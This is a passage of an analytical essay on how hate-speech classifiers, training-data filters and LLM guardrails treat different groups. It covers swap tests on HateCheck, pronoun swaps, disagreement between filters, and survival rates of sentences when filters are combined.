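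HateCheck fills the same sentence templates with seven group names: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers on these sentences. One, based on the language model BERT, correctly classified only 34.9% of the sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. Most of the templates are hateful, so this classifier must have missed more than half of the hate against women. Perspective was about 80% accurate for every group.

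In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wenchang Wang and Yue Song repeated the swap in September 2026 with four current general-purpose models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They prompted each model to label a text "hateful" or "non-hateful" and briefly give a reason. HateCheck has 421 templates that exist in an identical version for all seven groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 are not.

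For each group *g*, Wang and Song calculated

excess error of *g* = (1/*T*) × Σₜ [*e*(*t*, *g*) − (1/6) × Σₕ *e*(*t*, *h*)],

where *T* is the number of templates, *h* runs over the other six groups, and *e*(*t*, *g*) is 1 if the model misclassifies template *t* when it names group *g* and 0 if it doesn't. They did this separately for hateful templates, where an error is missed hate, and for non-hateful ones, where it is a wrongful flag.

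Suppose a model misses a hateful sentence only when it names women. That sentence template adds 1 to the total excess error for women and subtracts a sixth from the total for each of the other six groups. If the model misses the sentence for all seven groups, the template adds nothing to any total. Excess error therefore measures only the difference the group name makes, not how hard the sentence is to classify.

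### Wrongful flags shrink under the swap

Before the swap, GLM seemed biased against text about Black people. It wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about them and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. HateCheck has 125 non-hateful statements about Black people, according to *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), so the 10.4% comes from 13 statements.

Eight of the 13 contained reclaimed slurs. HateCheck has such sentences for only some of its groups, and they can't be swapped between groups because a slur for one has no exact equivalent for another. On the 421 shared templates, GLM's excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). On 96 templates, that is three or four sentences.

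Wang and Song conclude that the apparent differences in wrongful flags mostly disappear. That is fair, although GLM's interval just excludes zero. With 28 combinations of model and group, chance alone would make one or two intervals exclude zero. The name may have a small effect, but this is weak evidence for it.

A filter that removes reclaimed slurs removes more of Black people's speech than other people's, even if it never reacts to the word "Black". Swapping the group name shows that the slur causes the removals, so the filter would need a different fix, one that lets it recognise when a group is using the word about itself.

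The small number of non-hateful templates also limits what the test can rule out. For DeepSeek, the excess in wrongful flags for women is 0.0 points, with an interval of 0.0 to 0.0. The interval has no width because the researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling the templates, and the name made no difference in any of the 96. It could still make a difference in up to about 3% of similar sentences.

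### Hate against women still goes unnoticed

The results for hateful sentences are quite different:

| Model | Hateful templates where the name changes the decision | Excess missed hate, women (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

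Hy4's excess equals 27 of the 325 hateful templates. Immigrants are the only other group with an interval above zero, and Hy4's excess for them was 2.9 points. All four models scored very well on the usual measure, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on hateful and non-hateful text. Their scores ranged from 0.953 to 0.966, and Hy4 was within 0.01 of the best.

Hy4 missed openly hostile sentences such as "Women are just so sickening" and "I really can't stand women like you". Of its 32 misses, eight were direct statements of hatred or disgust, and nine used altered spellings.

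### What reasons did the models give?

Hy4 let through "I really can't stand women like you", with the explanation that it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". When the sentence named trans people instead, Hy4 classified it as hate speech against a group. Wang and Song searched the models' explanations for similar wording and found the same contrast in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women and classified correctly for other groups. They also found it in nine of DeepSeek's 16 such templates and four of GLM's six.

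The models' reading is partly defensible, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. Someone who threatens to "murder that woman" may have nothing against women in general. HateCheck doesn't include men, so its results can't show whether the models treat "that man" the same way. But this defence doesn't cover "Women are just so sickening", and HateCheck's annotators judged the sentences about women hateful too.

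The models were also inconsistent about personal abuse. All four made the same mistake on 26 HateCheck texts. In 24 of these, they labelled as hate speech abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck doesn't protect, such as "You are human garbage". Hy4 therefore treated a personal insult that mentioned no group as hateful, but excused an insult to women on the grounds that it was personal. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its decision, and here it looks like a poor account of the rule Hy4 applied.

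Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was statistically significant, so the definition may have helped a little or not at all. A clear gap remained in both models.

The models' stated reasons suggest why. The definition identifies women as a protected group, which was information the models already had, but it doesn't specify when an insult to "women like you" counts as an attack on the group. Even with the definition in its prompt, DeepSeek did not flag the murder threat against a woman because it "does not target her for being a member of a protected group". It flagged the same threat against each of the other six groups.

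The definition did worsen the treatment of immigrants. It mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 then missed 13 statements about immigrants that it had previously caught, on the grounds that the definition didn't list immigrants. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. An operator who adds a list of protected groups to a prompt should therefore check how the model treats groups left off the list.

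Training labels may help to explain why women are the exception. Two earlier experiments used the same collection of tweets, which people had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. Röttger and colleagues counted the offensive tweets as non-hateful, and the BERT classifier trained on those labels missed most of the hate against women. Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, counted the offensive tweets as abusive, and their classifier was more likely to give high abuse scores to harmless sentences about women than to those about men.

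Both results would make sense if annotators had marked much of the sexism as offensive rather than hateful. One classifier would learn that abuse of women isn't hate, and the other that words for women are a sign of abuse. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two experiments also used different kinds of classifier and different test sentences. It may not apply to current language models. Still, the direction of a filter's bias may depend on where its developers draw the line between offensive and hateful.

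### Can both studies be right?

The two swap studies addressed different questions, so their results on wrongful flags conflict less than they seem to. Proebsting and colleagues found large effects for LGBT and white people, while Wang and Song found little effect for any group.

Proebsting and colleagues tested moderation services in 2024, and Wang and Song tested newer models from different companies. The services also flagged content for reasons other than hate. OpenAI's filter tended to flag text about sexual orientation as sexual, a mistake that a model limited to the labels "hateful" and "non-hateful" can't make. White people aren't among HateCheck's seven groups, so the later study has no result to compare with the largest ratio for the Claude-based filter.

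The result also depends, less obviously, on which groups are compared. Wang and Song compare seven frequently targeted groups only with one another. If a filter wrongly flagged 20% of the acceptable sentences about each of these groups, but only 2% of the same sentences when they were about teachers, all seven groups would still have an excess error of zero.

In 2020, Perspective's accuracy hardly varied among HateCheck's groups, yet it wrongly flagged 96% of sentences like "No [group] deserves to die" and 46% of positive ones like "I love [group]". *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) found that replacing one religion with another barely changed Perspective's scores in a small sample, and suggests that the classifier may have treated every mention of religion as similarly toxic. Showing that a filter treats any mention of a protected group this way would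 require matching sentences about people outside those groups, such as "I love teachers", which HateCheck doesn't include.

Wang and Song could have missed over-flagging that was shared across groups, but in these models it was modest on average, at least for short and clearly worded sentences. Their worst model had a balanced accuracy of 0.953, so even if it caught all the hate, it wrongly flagged at most 9.4% of HateCheck's non-hateful texts. GLM flagged at most 3.6% of these texts for any group except Black people. Shared over-flagging can be worse for particular kinds of sentence. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 texts that quote hate to condemn it, and because it did so about equally for every group, these errors barely affect the excess.

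The studies don't conflict over women at all, because Proebsting and colleagues used only acceptable text and couldn't have detected missed hate.

Swap tests, which change only the group name, show that some filters respond differently to some names. The clearest cases are OpenAI's retired filter, which removed harmless text containing LGBT words, and two current models, which leave hate against women in place. For most other names, the tests find little or no difference, so much of the over-flagging in ordinary comments must depend on the rest of the text, or on how a name and its context combine.

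### Swapping only the pronoun

Neither study tested pronouns, although the published survival rates compare We, They and the feminine They. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) changed only the pronoun, between "you" and "they", in comments from news sites and asked two current Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, to judge them. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they".

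The main test used replies that contained "you" and that fewer than 20% of human raters had called toxic. These are the shares that each model flagged before and after the change:

| Change | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "You" to "they" | 28.4% to 19.5% | 33.6% to 21.9% |
| "They" to "you" (in replies without "you") | 9.8% to 14.6% | 13.8% to 20.1% |

Changing the pronoun can make a sentence awkward, so the researchers also had Sonnet paraphrase the comments in both forms while keeping the tone. The result barely changed. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the versions with "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person.

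Haiku's flag rate rose much more with the word "you" than a human rater's did. Among comments that most raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those containing it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two sets. A higher flag rate for "you" isn't necessarily a mistake, since an insult addressed to someone may be worse than one about an absent person.

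Replies deeper in a conversation use "you" more often, so Haiku's labels make long conversations seem to grow more toxic, though the human ratings show no such rise. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself didn't help either, and made this false trend about a fifth steeper.

The experiment shows that a pronoun alone can change a current model's decision, but "you" and "they" differ in who is addressed, not in gender or group membership. Three other studies come close to testing whether changing only a pronoun's gender affects a filter, but none does so. Sobhani and colleagues included "she", "he" and "they" in their templates but combined the results with those for nouns such as "woman" and "man". *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) changes the pronoun in a prompt and scores what a model writes next, which tests text generation rather than filtering. *Multilingual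 HateCheck* (2022) has Mandarin templates, but they refer to women with the noun 女人 rather than a pronoun.

There appears to be no published test of a current moderation filter that swaps only "we" and "they", "he" and "she", or 他们 and 她们. It is therefore still unknown why Perspective gives the feminine "they" higher toxicity scores.

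## Do different filters remove the same groups' sentences?

If automated filters in general are biased against a group, filters built by different people in different ways should all remove that group's sentences too often. The affected groups should vary between filters if the bias is specific to particular filters, as the worst-affected group did in the audit by Proebsting and colleagues. A direct test is to give several filters the same sentences.

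In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues tested four training-data filters and three guardrail models on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training data for language models. Two of the filters are word lists. The list used for C4 most often matches sexual words, and Hatebase is a list of slurs. The other two filters, HateBERT and one from the Dolma project, are toxicity classifiers.

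### The guardrails follow a list of sexual words

These are the percentages of sentences that each filter flagged, by the group mentioned:

| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| C4 word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
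| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

All three guardrails and the C4 list flagged transgender mentions much more often than cisgender ones, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The slur list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, and mentions of men and women at similar rates. The Dolma classifier flagged the groups at nearly the same rates in both comparisons, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing.

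Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all their filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups, particularly transgender people, women and Central Americans. Their figures don't support this for every filter, because the slur list and the Dolma classifier flagged mentions of Central Americans less often than mentions of people from any other region.

The Central American rates are the most extreme in the study. Producing all seven published percentages takes at least 458 sentences, so a tiny sample doesn't explain them. The 99.3% rate means that nearly every sentence contained a word from the C4 list. The United Nations classifies Mexico as part of Central America, so a likely explanation is that many of the sentences came from pornographic sites that advertise by nationality. If so, the pornography probably triggered the guardrails.

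The same link appears across the study's ten world regions. The C4 list's flag rates rank the regions in nearly the same order as Llama Guard's and Qwen3Guard's, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for both (1 would mean an identical order). The correlation is only 0.55 for MD-Judge, mostly because of Eastern Europe, where the percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 63 sentences. Guardrails don't use the list, so presumably both flag sexual content, which is more common in web text about some groups than others.

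### Most web sentences are missing from these rates

The percentages in the table don't apply to ordinary web text. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran the C4 list over Common Crawl, it removed 2.3% of mentions of Western men and 4.2% of mentions of Western women. In the June study, the same list flagged 47.3% of sentences about men and 61.4% of sentences about women.

The most likely reason is that the June rates cover only sentences that at least one of the seven filters had already flagged. The four training-data filters can't have flagged all of those sentences. Their rates for men add up to 76.9%, so at least 23.1% of the sentences about men must have passed all four.

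Selection of this kind can reverse a comparison. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two invented groups, F and G, and two filters that never flag the same sentence:

| | Group F | Group G |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by filter 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Flagged by filter 2 | 80 | 10 |
| Flagged by at least one | 100 | 20 |
| Filter 1's rate among all sentences | 2% | 1% |
| Filter 1's rate among flagged sentences | 20% | 50% |

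Filter 1 removes sentences about F twice as often as sentences about G. Among the flagged sentences, it seems much stricter with those about G, because many of the sentences about F were flagged only by filter 2.

This may explain the odd result for the slur list. The C4 list and the guardrails flag many transgender mentions, which would enlarge that pool and reduce the slur list's share of it. If transgender mentions were 1.6 times as likely as cisgender ones to enter the pool, the slur list would have flagged both equally often in ordinary text.

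One finding survives the selection. A filter's rate among all sentences equals its rate in the pool multiplied by the share of the group's sentences that entered the pool, and that share is the same for every filter. In the pool, Llama Guard flagged transgender mentions 1.77 times as often as cisgender ones and the slur list 0.61 times as often. The unknown share would change both ratios by the same factor, so Llama Guard's would still be 2.9 times the slur list's. The two filters can't both be neutral between the groups, although the published rates don't show which one departs from neutrality, or by how much. (This assumes that the pool contains every flagged sentence, or an even sample of them.)

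The study's totals don't make the pool any clearer. It reports counts of 72,659 and 257,210 sentences, which add up to 329,869, but gives the total as 308,308. Either the researchers counted 21,561 sentences twice or one of the figures is wrong.

### Removal rates for named people

The earlier experiment avoids the selection problem because it counted all mentions, whether or not a filter had flagged them. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples from Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents, and searched them for the names of real people. They matched the names to a database of 10.8 million people that records gender and origin, and found about 128,000 mentions in each sample. "Post-colonial" here includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. These are the percentages of mentions that each filter removed:

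| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Resemblance to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

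The first five, all moderation filters, come closest to a shared pattern. All five removed mentions of Western women more often than mentions of Western men, though Perspective's difference is tiny. The paper's claim that these filters always remove women more often is slightly too strong, because the slur list removed 0.6% of mentions of post-colonial men and 0.5% of mentions of Western women.

The last two, which don't look for harmful content, removed mentions of men more often and removed far more text overall. A developer who used the Reddit-based classifier would lose about 38,000 mentions of Western men from each sample, compared with about 2,000 with the C4 list. So in this experiment, whether mentions of women or men were removed more often depended on the filter.

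Part of the moderation gap comes from the sentences' subject matter. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women whose mentions the moderation filters removed, but it wasn't in the top five for Western women in the unfiltered text. For Western men, the top five occupations were the same in the removed mentions as in the unfiltered text, and for post-colonial men only one of the five differed. This fits with the filters reacting to sexual content, though it doesn't rule out that they also react to women's names. The experiment covers only people with Wikipedia entries, so it can't show what happens to sentences about women in general.

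### Whose writing did the C4 list remove?

The C4 list also removes some groups' own writing more often than others'. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on tweets to sort web documents by the variety of English they most resembled. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in what the researchers call Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% to 7% of those in the other varieties.

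They also looked at 22 expressions that name a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. Documents mentioning a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed, whether the word was "heterosexual", "gay" or "lesbian". A list that contains "sex" will remove a lot of writing about any orientation.

Length probably matters too, because a single banned word removes a whole document and long documents have more chances to contain one. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, which made up 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those it kept. If documents about one subject tend to be longer than documents about another, a list like this will remove more of them even if banned words are equally common in the text about each subject.

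African American English makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4. At the published removal rate, it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list, so most of the shortage must come from the web pages the makers started with or the filters they ran before the list. The model that sorted the documents may also have missed some African American English, since it had learned from tweets rather than web pages.

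### How often do filters agree on a sentence?

Two filters can flag the same share of a group's sentences without flagging the same sentences. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on individual sentences, after allowing for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two filters each flag 100 of 1,000 sentences, with 60 in common. They agree on the 60 that both flag and the 860 that both pass, which is 92% of the total. Two filters flagging 10% at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56.

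Most of the 92% agreement comes from sentences that neither filter flags, so the figure makes the two filters look more alike than they are. Dropping those sentences distorts kappa in the other direction. Among the 140 sentences that at least one filter flagged, the two agree on 60, which is fewer than chance would predict, and kappa falls to −0.40. A pool of sentences selected by seven filters would distort kappa less, because it includes sentences that these two pass and another filter flags. Even so, kappa from such a pool would probably understate how often filters agree on ordinary text.

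Stranisci and Hardmeier published enough counts to estimate kappa for three toxicity classifiers on text that no filter had selected. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, Profanity-check 2,155 and the Dolma classifier 2,649. These are the overlaps, with the kappas they imply:

| Pair | Overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective and Profanity-check | 90% of Perspective's flags | about 0.3 |
| Perspective and Dolma | 77% of Perspective's flags | about 0.2 |
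| Profanity-check and Dolma | 35.8% of Dolma's flags | about 0.4 |

Perspective and Profanity-check, the pair with the 90% overlap, have a low kappa because Profanity-check flagged nearly five times as many sentences. It flagged almost every sentence that Perspective did, so the two differ mainly in strictness. Profanity-check and the Dolma classifier are about equally strict, but they mostly flagged different sentences. Both still removed sentences about Western women several times as often as sentences about Western men.

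Guardrails agree somewhat more closely. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a safety test for chatbots that look up documents before answering, compared three automated judges of the chatbots' answers. Llama Guard and a similar model, WildGuard, had a kappa of 0.66, and the other two pairs had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. Each judge was more sensitive to some kinds of harm than others, but averages over many answers showed broadly the same trends with all three. The judges rated whole answers, many of them to harmful requests, so their agreement on web sentences about particular groups could be higher or lower.

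### Agreement between filters doesn't make them right

Filters that agree may be making the same mistake. The two annotators in the June study, both interns, would have kept about 90% of the flagged sentences in a sample weighted towards disagreement. Stranisci and colleagues call the exercise a first pass.

The annotators' reasons are more informative than the percentage. They wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information and 54 because they expressed a political viewpoint. One of the 54 accuses the Democratic Party of letting in large numbers of foreigners to gain voters. All three guardrails flagged it, but none of the four training-data filters did. An annotator objected that removing it would lose a political viewpoint, but another reader might well call it a hateful conspiracy theory and think it was right to flag it.

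Sexual content caused the same difficulty. The annotators would have removed 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities but kept 22 so that sex workers remained visible. Both sets include escort advertisements that differ little in tone. A filter has no obvious way to reproduce that distinction, and two other annotators might have drawn it differently.

### Seven systems and 125 groups

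Web sentences about different groups differ in subject, as the Central American mentions suggest. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, avoided this by constructing their sentences. They combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, such as "are a plague on society", and usually added a call to act. This gave 958,500 hateful sentences, which corresponds to 54 hateful phrases, although the paper describes 55. They added 318,750 positive sentences and 60,000 neutral ones.

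The researchers ran the sentences through seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and four general-purpose models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). On a scale from 0 to 1, the systems' average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service.

Those averages exaggerate the disagreement, because the scores don't mean the same thing. The general-purpose models rated hatefulness from 1 to 10, while the moderation services returned their confidence that a text broke a rule. OpenAI's service appeared to flag text scoring above 0.40 and Mistral's text above 0.629, so the same score of 0.5 would lead to removal by one and not the other. Comparing two groups within each system is safer:

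| System | Hate against Christians | Hate against "woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |

All six systems scored hate against Christians higher than hate against "woke people", but the size of the difference varied widely. OpenAI's average for "woke people" is close to its threshold, so it probably let through many hateful sentences about them. Mistral's averages for both groups are far above its own threshold. A company that switched from one service to the other could change one group's protection much more than another's.

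Some of this reflects differences in policy. Many definitions of hate speech cover religion but not political opinions, so a system that applies one should score an insult lower when it is aimed at "woke people" than when it is aimed at a religious group. Across all seven systems, average scores were highest for hate about sexual orientation (0.822), race (0.786) and gender (0.769), and lowest for education (0.557) and interest groups such as animal rights activists (0.500). Scores also varied least for the first three categories, partly because scores near the top of the scale have less room to vary, so the smaller variation is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

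Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and each general-purpose model gave nearly the same answers whichever prompt they used. Answers varied much more between models than between prompts, so careless prompting doesn't explain the disagreement.

### Positive sentences divide the systems differently

The positive sentences matter more for the question of over-removal. Most systems gave those without slurs average scores below 0.02. Mistral's moderation service and Perspective averaged about 0.1, and both gave raised scores to praise of white-collar workers, blind people and Republicans. These three groups have little in common, which counts against the idea that all filters share a single bias.

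Fasching and Lelkes treat these scores as a measure of false positives, but an average score doesn't show how many sentences a filter would remove. With an average of 0.1, Mistral's service would remove a tenth of the sentences if one in ten scored close to 1, but none if every sentence scored 0.1. The paper doesn't report the share of positive sentences that each system flagged, or separate results for the neutral sentences.

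The most extreme scores are also the easiest to defend. Mistral's service gave positive statements about white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members average scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.02 and 0.03. Many people would want a filter to remove "All KKK members are great people", so it is odd to count its removal as a false positive.

The systems also disagreed about slurs in positive sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people". Claude scored those with slurs for Black people between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude would therefore be more likely to remove a reclaimed slur, and OpenAI's service would be more likely to leave up a slur surrounded by friendly wording. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, so its averages leave out some of the hardest cases.

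### When one filter follows another

A sentence usually has to pass several filters. If the first would remove a share *r*₁ of a group's sentences, the second a share *r*₂, and both would remove the same share *b*, then

survival rate = 1 − *r*₁ − *r*₂ + *b*.

If the filters work independently, *b* is *r*₁ × *r*₂. If they tend to remove the same sentences, *b* is larger and more sentences survive.

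Suppose that each of two filters, used alone, would remove 20% of the sentences about group H and 10% of those about group K:

| Relation between the filters | H survives | K survives | Survival gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both remove the same sentences | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| Half of each filter's removals are the same | 70% | 85% | 15 |
| Independent | 64% | 81% | 17 |
| No removals in common | 60% | 80% | 20 |

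Filters that remove the same sentences therefore do less harm in sequence than filters that remove different ones, because the second has little left to remove. If the second filter were independent and had the opposite bias, removing 10% of H sentences and 20% of K sentences, 72% of each group's sentences would survive and there would be no gap.

The reverse holds when the filters belong to competing websites and a writer rejected by one can try another. If two filters each block 20% of the posts about H, 4% of those posts are rejected everywhere when the filters are independent, and 20% when both block the same posts. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this effect by dividing the observed rate of rejection everywhere by the rate expected from independent systems. For two filters that block the same posts, the result would be 20% divided by 4%, or 5.

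Two filters can also produce a gap together when neither produces one alone. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) showed that a series of fair decisions may not be fair as a whole. Suppose that each filter wrongly removes 10% of the acceptable sentences about each group. If both filters wrongly remove the same sentences about K but different ones about H, then 90% of K's acceptable sentences survive and only 80% of H's. Testing each filter separately would not reveal this gap.

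*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) considers the further complication that a later decision may depend on who remains after an earlier one. This applies to the overlap rule behind the published survival rates for We, They and the feminine They, because whether it keeps a sentence depends on the others in the pool. For example, suppose there are 2,000 sentences, any two of which overlap with a probability of one in 1,000, and a moderation filter removes half of them at random. If moderation comes first, the milder overlap rule then keeps about 693 of the remaining 1,000. If the overlap rule comes first, it keeps about 1,099 and moderation cuts these to about 549, so moderating first leaves about a quarter more sentences.

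The rates for named people show that when two filters are combined, the one that removes more can determine which group loses more mentions. If a developer ran the Reddit-based classifier and then the C4 word list, and the two were independent, about 54% of the mentions of Western men would survive (0.554 × 0.977) and 64% of the mentions of Western women (0.669 × 0.958). The pair would remove mentions of men more often, even though the word list alone removes mentions of women almost twice as often. This holds even if the filters aren't independent. For example, if they had no removals in common, 53% of the men's mentions and 63% of the women's would survive.

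Stranisci and colleagues describe a sequence in which filters remove mentions of marginalised groups before training and guardrails suppress them again when people use the model. The combined effect can't be calculated by multiplying the two survival rates, because the filters process different sentences. The first deletes web text, while the guardrail checks sentences written by a model trained on the remaining text. If the first filter removed mostly pornography about women, the model might write fewer sexual sentences about them, and the guardrail would have less to flag. If it removed ordinary writing as well, the model might learn little about women apart from stereotypes. Measuring the combined effect would require training the same model on filtered and unfiltered text and running the guardrail on what each version wrote.

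## Do instruction-tuned models lose more sentences than base models?

In the Mandarin study, the gap between the default and feminine forms of "they" averaged 3.2 percentage points in the five base models and 6.8 in the five instruction-tuned ones. This is weak evidence that tuning makes models write more uniformly about women. Randomly splitting the ten gaps into two sets of five would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time, and without Qwen-Plus the tuned average falls to 5.6.

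Instruction-tuned models generally didn't lose more sentences than base models. Four of the five tuned models kept between 80.7% and 89.7% of their default "They" sentences, while the base models kept 74.5% on average. The fifth, Qwen3-8B, lost far more than the base models did. The gap between "We" and the default "They" was also smaller in the tuned models, averaging 3.5 points compared with 8.1 in the base models.

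### Qwen3-8B before and after tuning

Qwen3-8B is the only model that Liu and colleagues tested in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The base version kept 67.8% of its default They sentences and the tuned version kept 22.9%, while the feminine gap grew from 0.6 to 5.2 points. With 2,000 sentences per pronoun, the margin of error on that growth would be about 3.8 points. The growth is therefore probably real, but tuning wasn't the only thing that changed between the two tests.

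The researchers gave base models only the opening words but gave tuned models a context sentence as well. (An earlier version of the paper mentions a "unified" template for both types, so the base models may have had the context too.)

The tuned version's survival rate fell by two thirds, even though the context should have helped it. This could be because Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers unless the user turns this off. The researchers kept only the first sentence of each reply, so if they left reasoning on, that sentence would often have been a stock remark about what the user wanted.

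The other four tuned models have no base version in the study. They are commercial services, and DeepSeek-V3 is many times larger than any of the base models, which have 6 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Comparing the two averages therefore mostly means comparing different products.

### The same prompt with and without tuning

The English study allows a better comparison, because some of its tuned models could continue a bare "We are" or "They are" just as base models do. Meta tuned OPT to make OPT-IML, the BigScience project tuned BLOOM to make BLOOMZ, and Databricks tuned Pythia to make Dolly 2.0. Hu and colleagues report these survival rates, in percent, for nine pairs of about the same size:

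| Base model | Tuned model | We: base | We: tuned | They: base | They: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | OPT-IML-1.3B | 36.1 | 34.5 | 48.1 | 48.0 |
| OPT-30B | OPT-IML-30B | 35.5 | 34.0 | 47.9 | 46.2 |
| BLOOM-560M | BLOOMZ-560M | 37.3 | 37.9 | 52.9 | 53.4 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | BLOOMZ-1B1 | 35.8 | 35.1 | 47.6 | 47.3 |
| BLOOM-1B7 | BLOOMZ-1B7 | 35.8 | 36.0 | 41.9 | 49.7 |
| BLOOM-3B | BLOOMZ-3B | 33.8 | 37.1 | 44.9 | 48.2 |
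| Pythia-2.8B | Dolly2.0-3B | 30.5 | 26.9 | 38.8 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Dolly2.0-7B | 31.9 | 30.5 | 42.9 | 44.7 |
| Pythia-12B | Dolly2.0-12B | 31.4 | 31.8 | 40.6 | 45.9 |

On average, the tuned models kept half a point less of their "We" sentences and two points more of their "They" sentences, so tuning itself caused almost no loss. But it widened the gap between the pronouns by 3.1 to 5.5 points in all three Dolly models, which shows that tuning can make survival less equal without lowering it much.

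OpenAI's models look like an exception. The base model davinci kept 75.8% of its "We" sentences and 81.0% of its "They" sentences, while the tuned text-davinci-003 kept 58.1% and 67.9%. But text-davinci-003 belongs to the later GPT-3.5 series, so the two are not the same model before and after tuning.

The nine pairs are also a biased sample of tuned models, because the bare prompt works only on tuned models that still behave much like base models, and most chatbots don't. OPT-IML, BLOOMZ and Dolly were trained on example answers but had no preference training, in which a model learns to produce the kind of answer that people rate highly. The table therefore can't show what full chatbot training does.

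### One model, two prompts

Six tuned models answered both the bare prompt and the one with a context sentence, so here the model stays the same and the prompt changes. The numbers are again survival rates in percent, with the gap in points:

| Model | Bare: We | Bare: They | Gap | Context: We | Context: They | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly2.0-3B | 26.9 | 40.7 | 13.8 | 60.4 | 68.0 | 7.6 |
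| Dolly2.0-7B | 30.5 | 44.7 | 14.2 | 64.4 | 72.3 | 7.9 |
| Dolly2.0-12B | 31.8 | 45.9 | 14.2 | 54.2 | 67.2 | 12.9 |
| Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct | 8.2 | 40.6 | 32.4 | 56.1 | 71.9 | 15.8 |
| text-bison | 26.5 | 30.6 | 4.1 | 60.0 | 79.7 | 19.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 58.1 | 67.9 | 9.8 | 55.9 | 78.7 | 22.9 |

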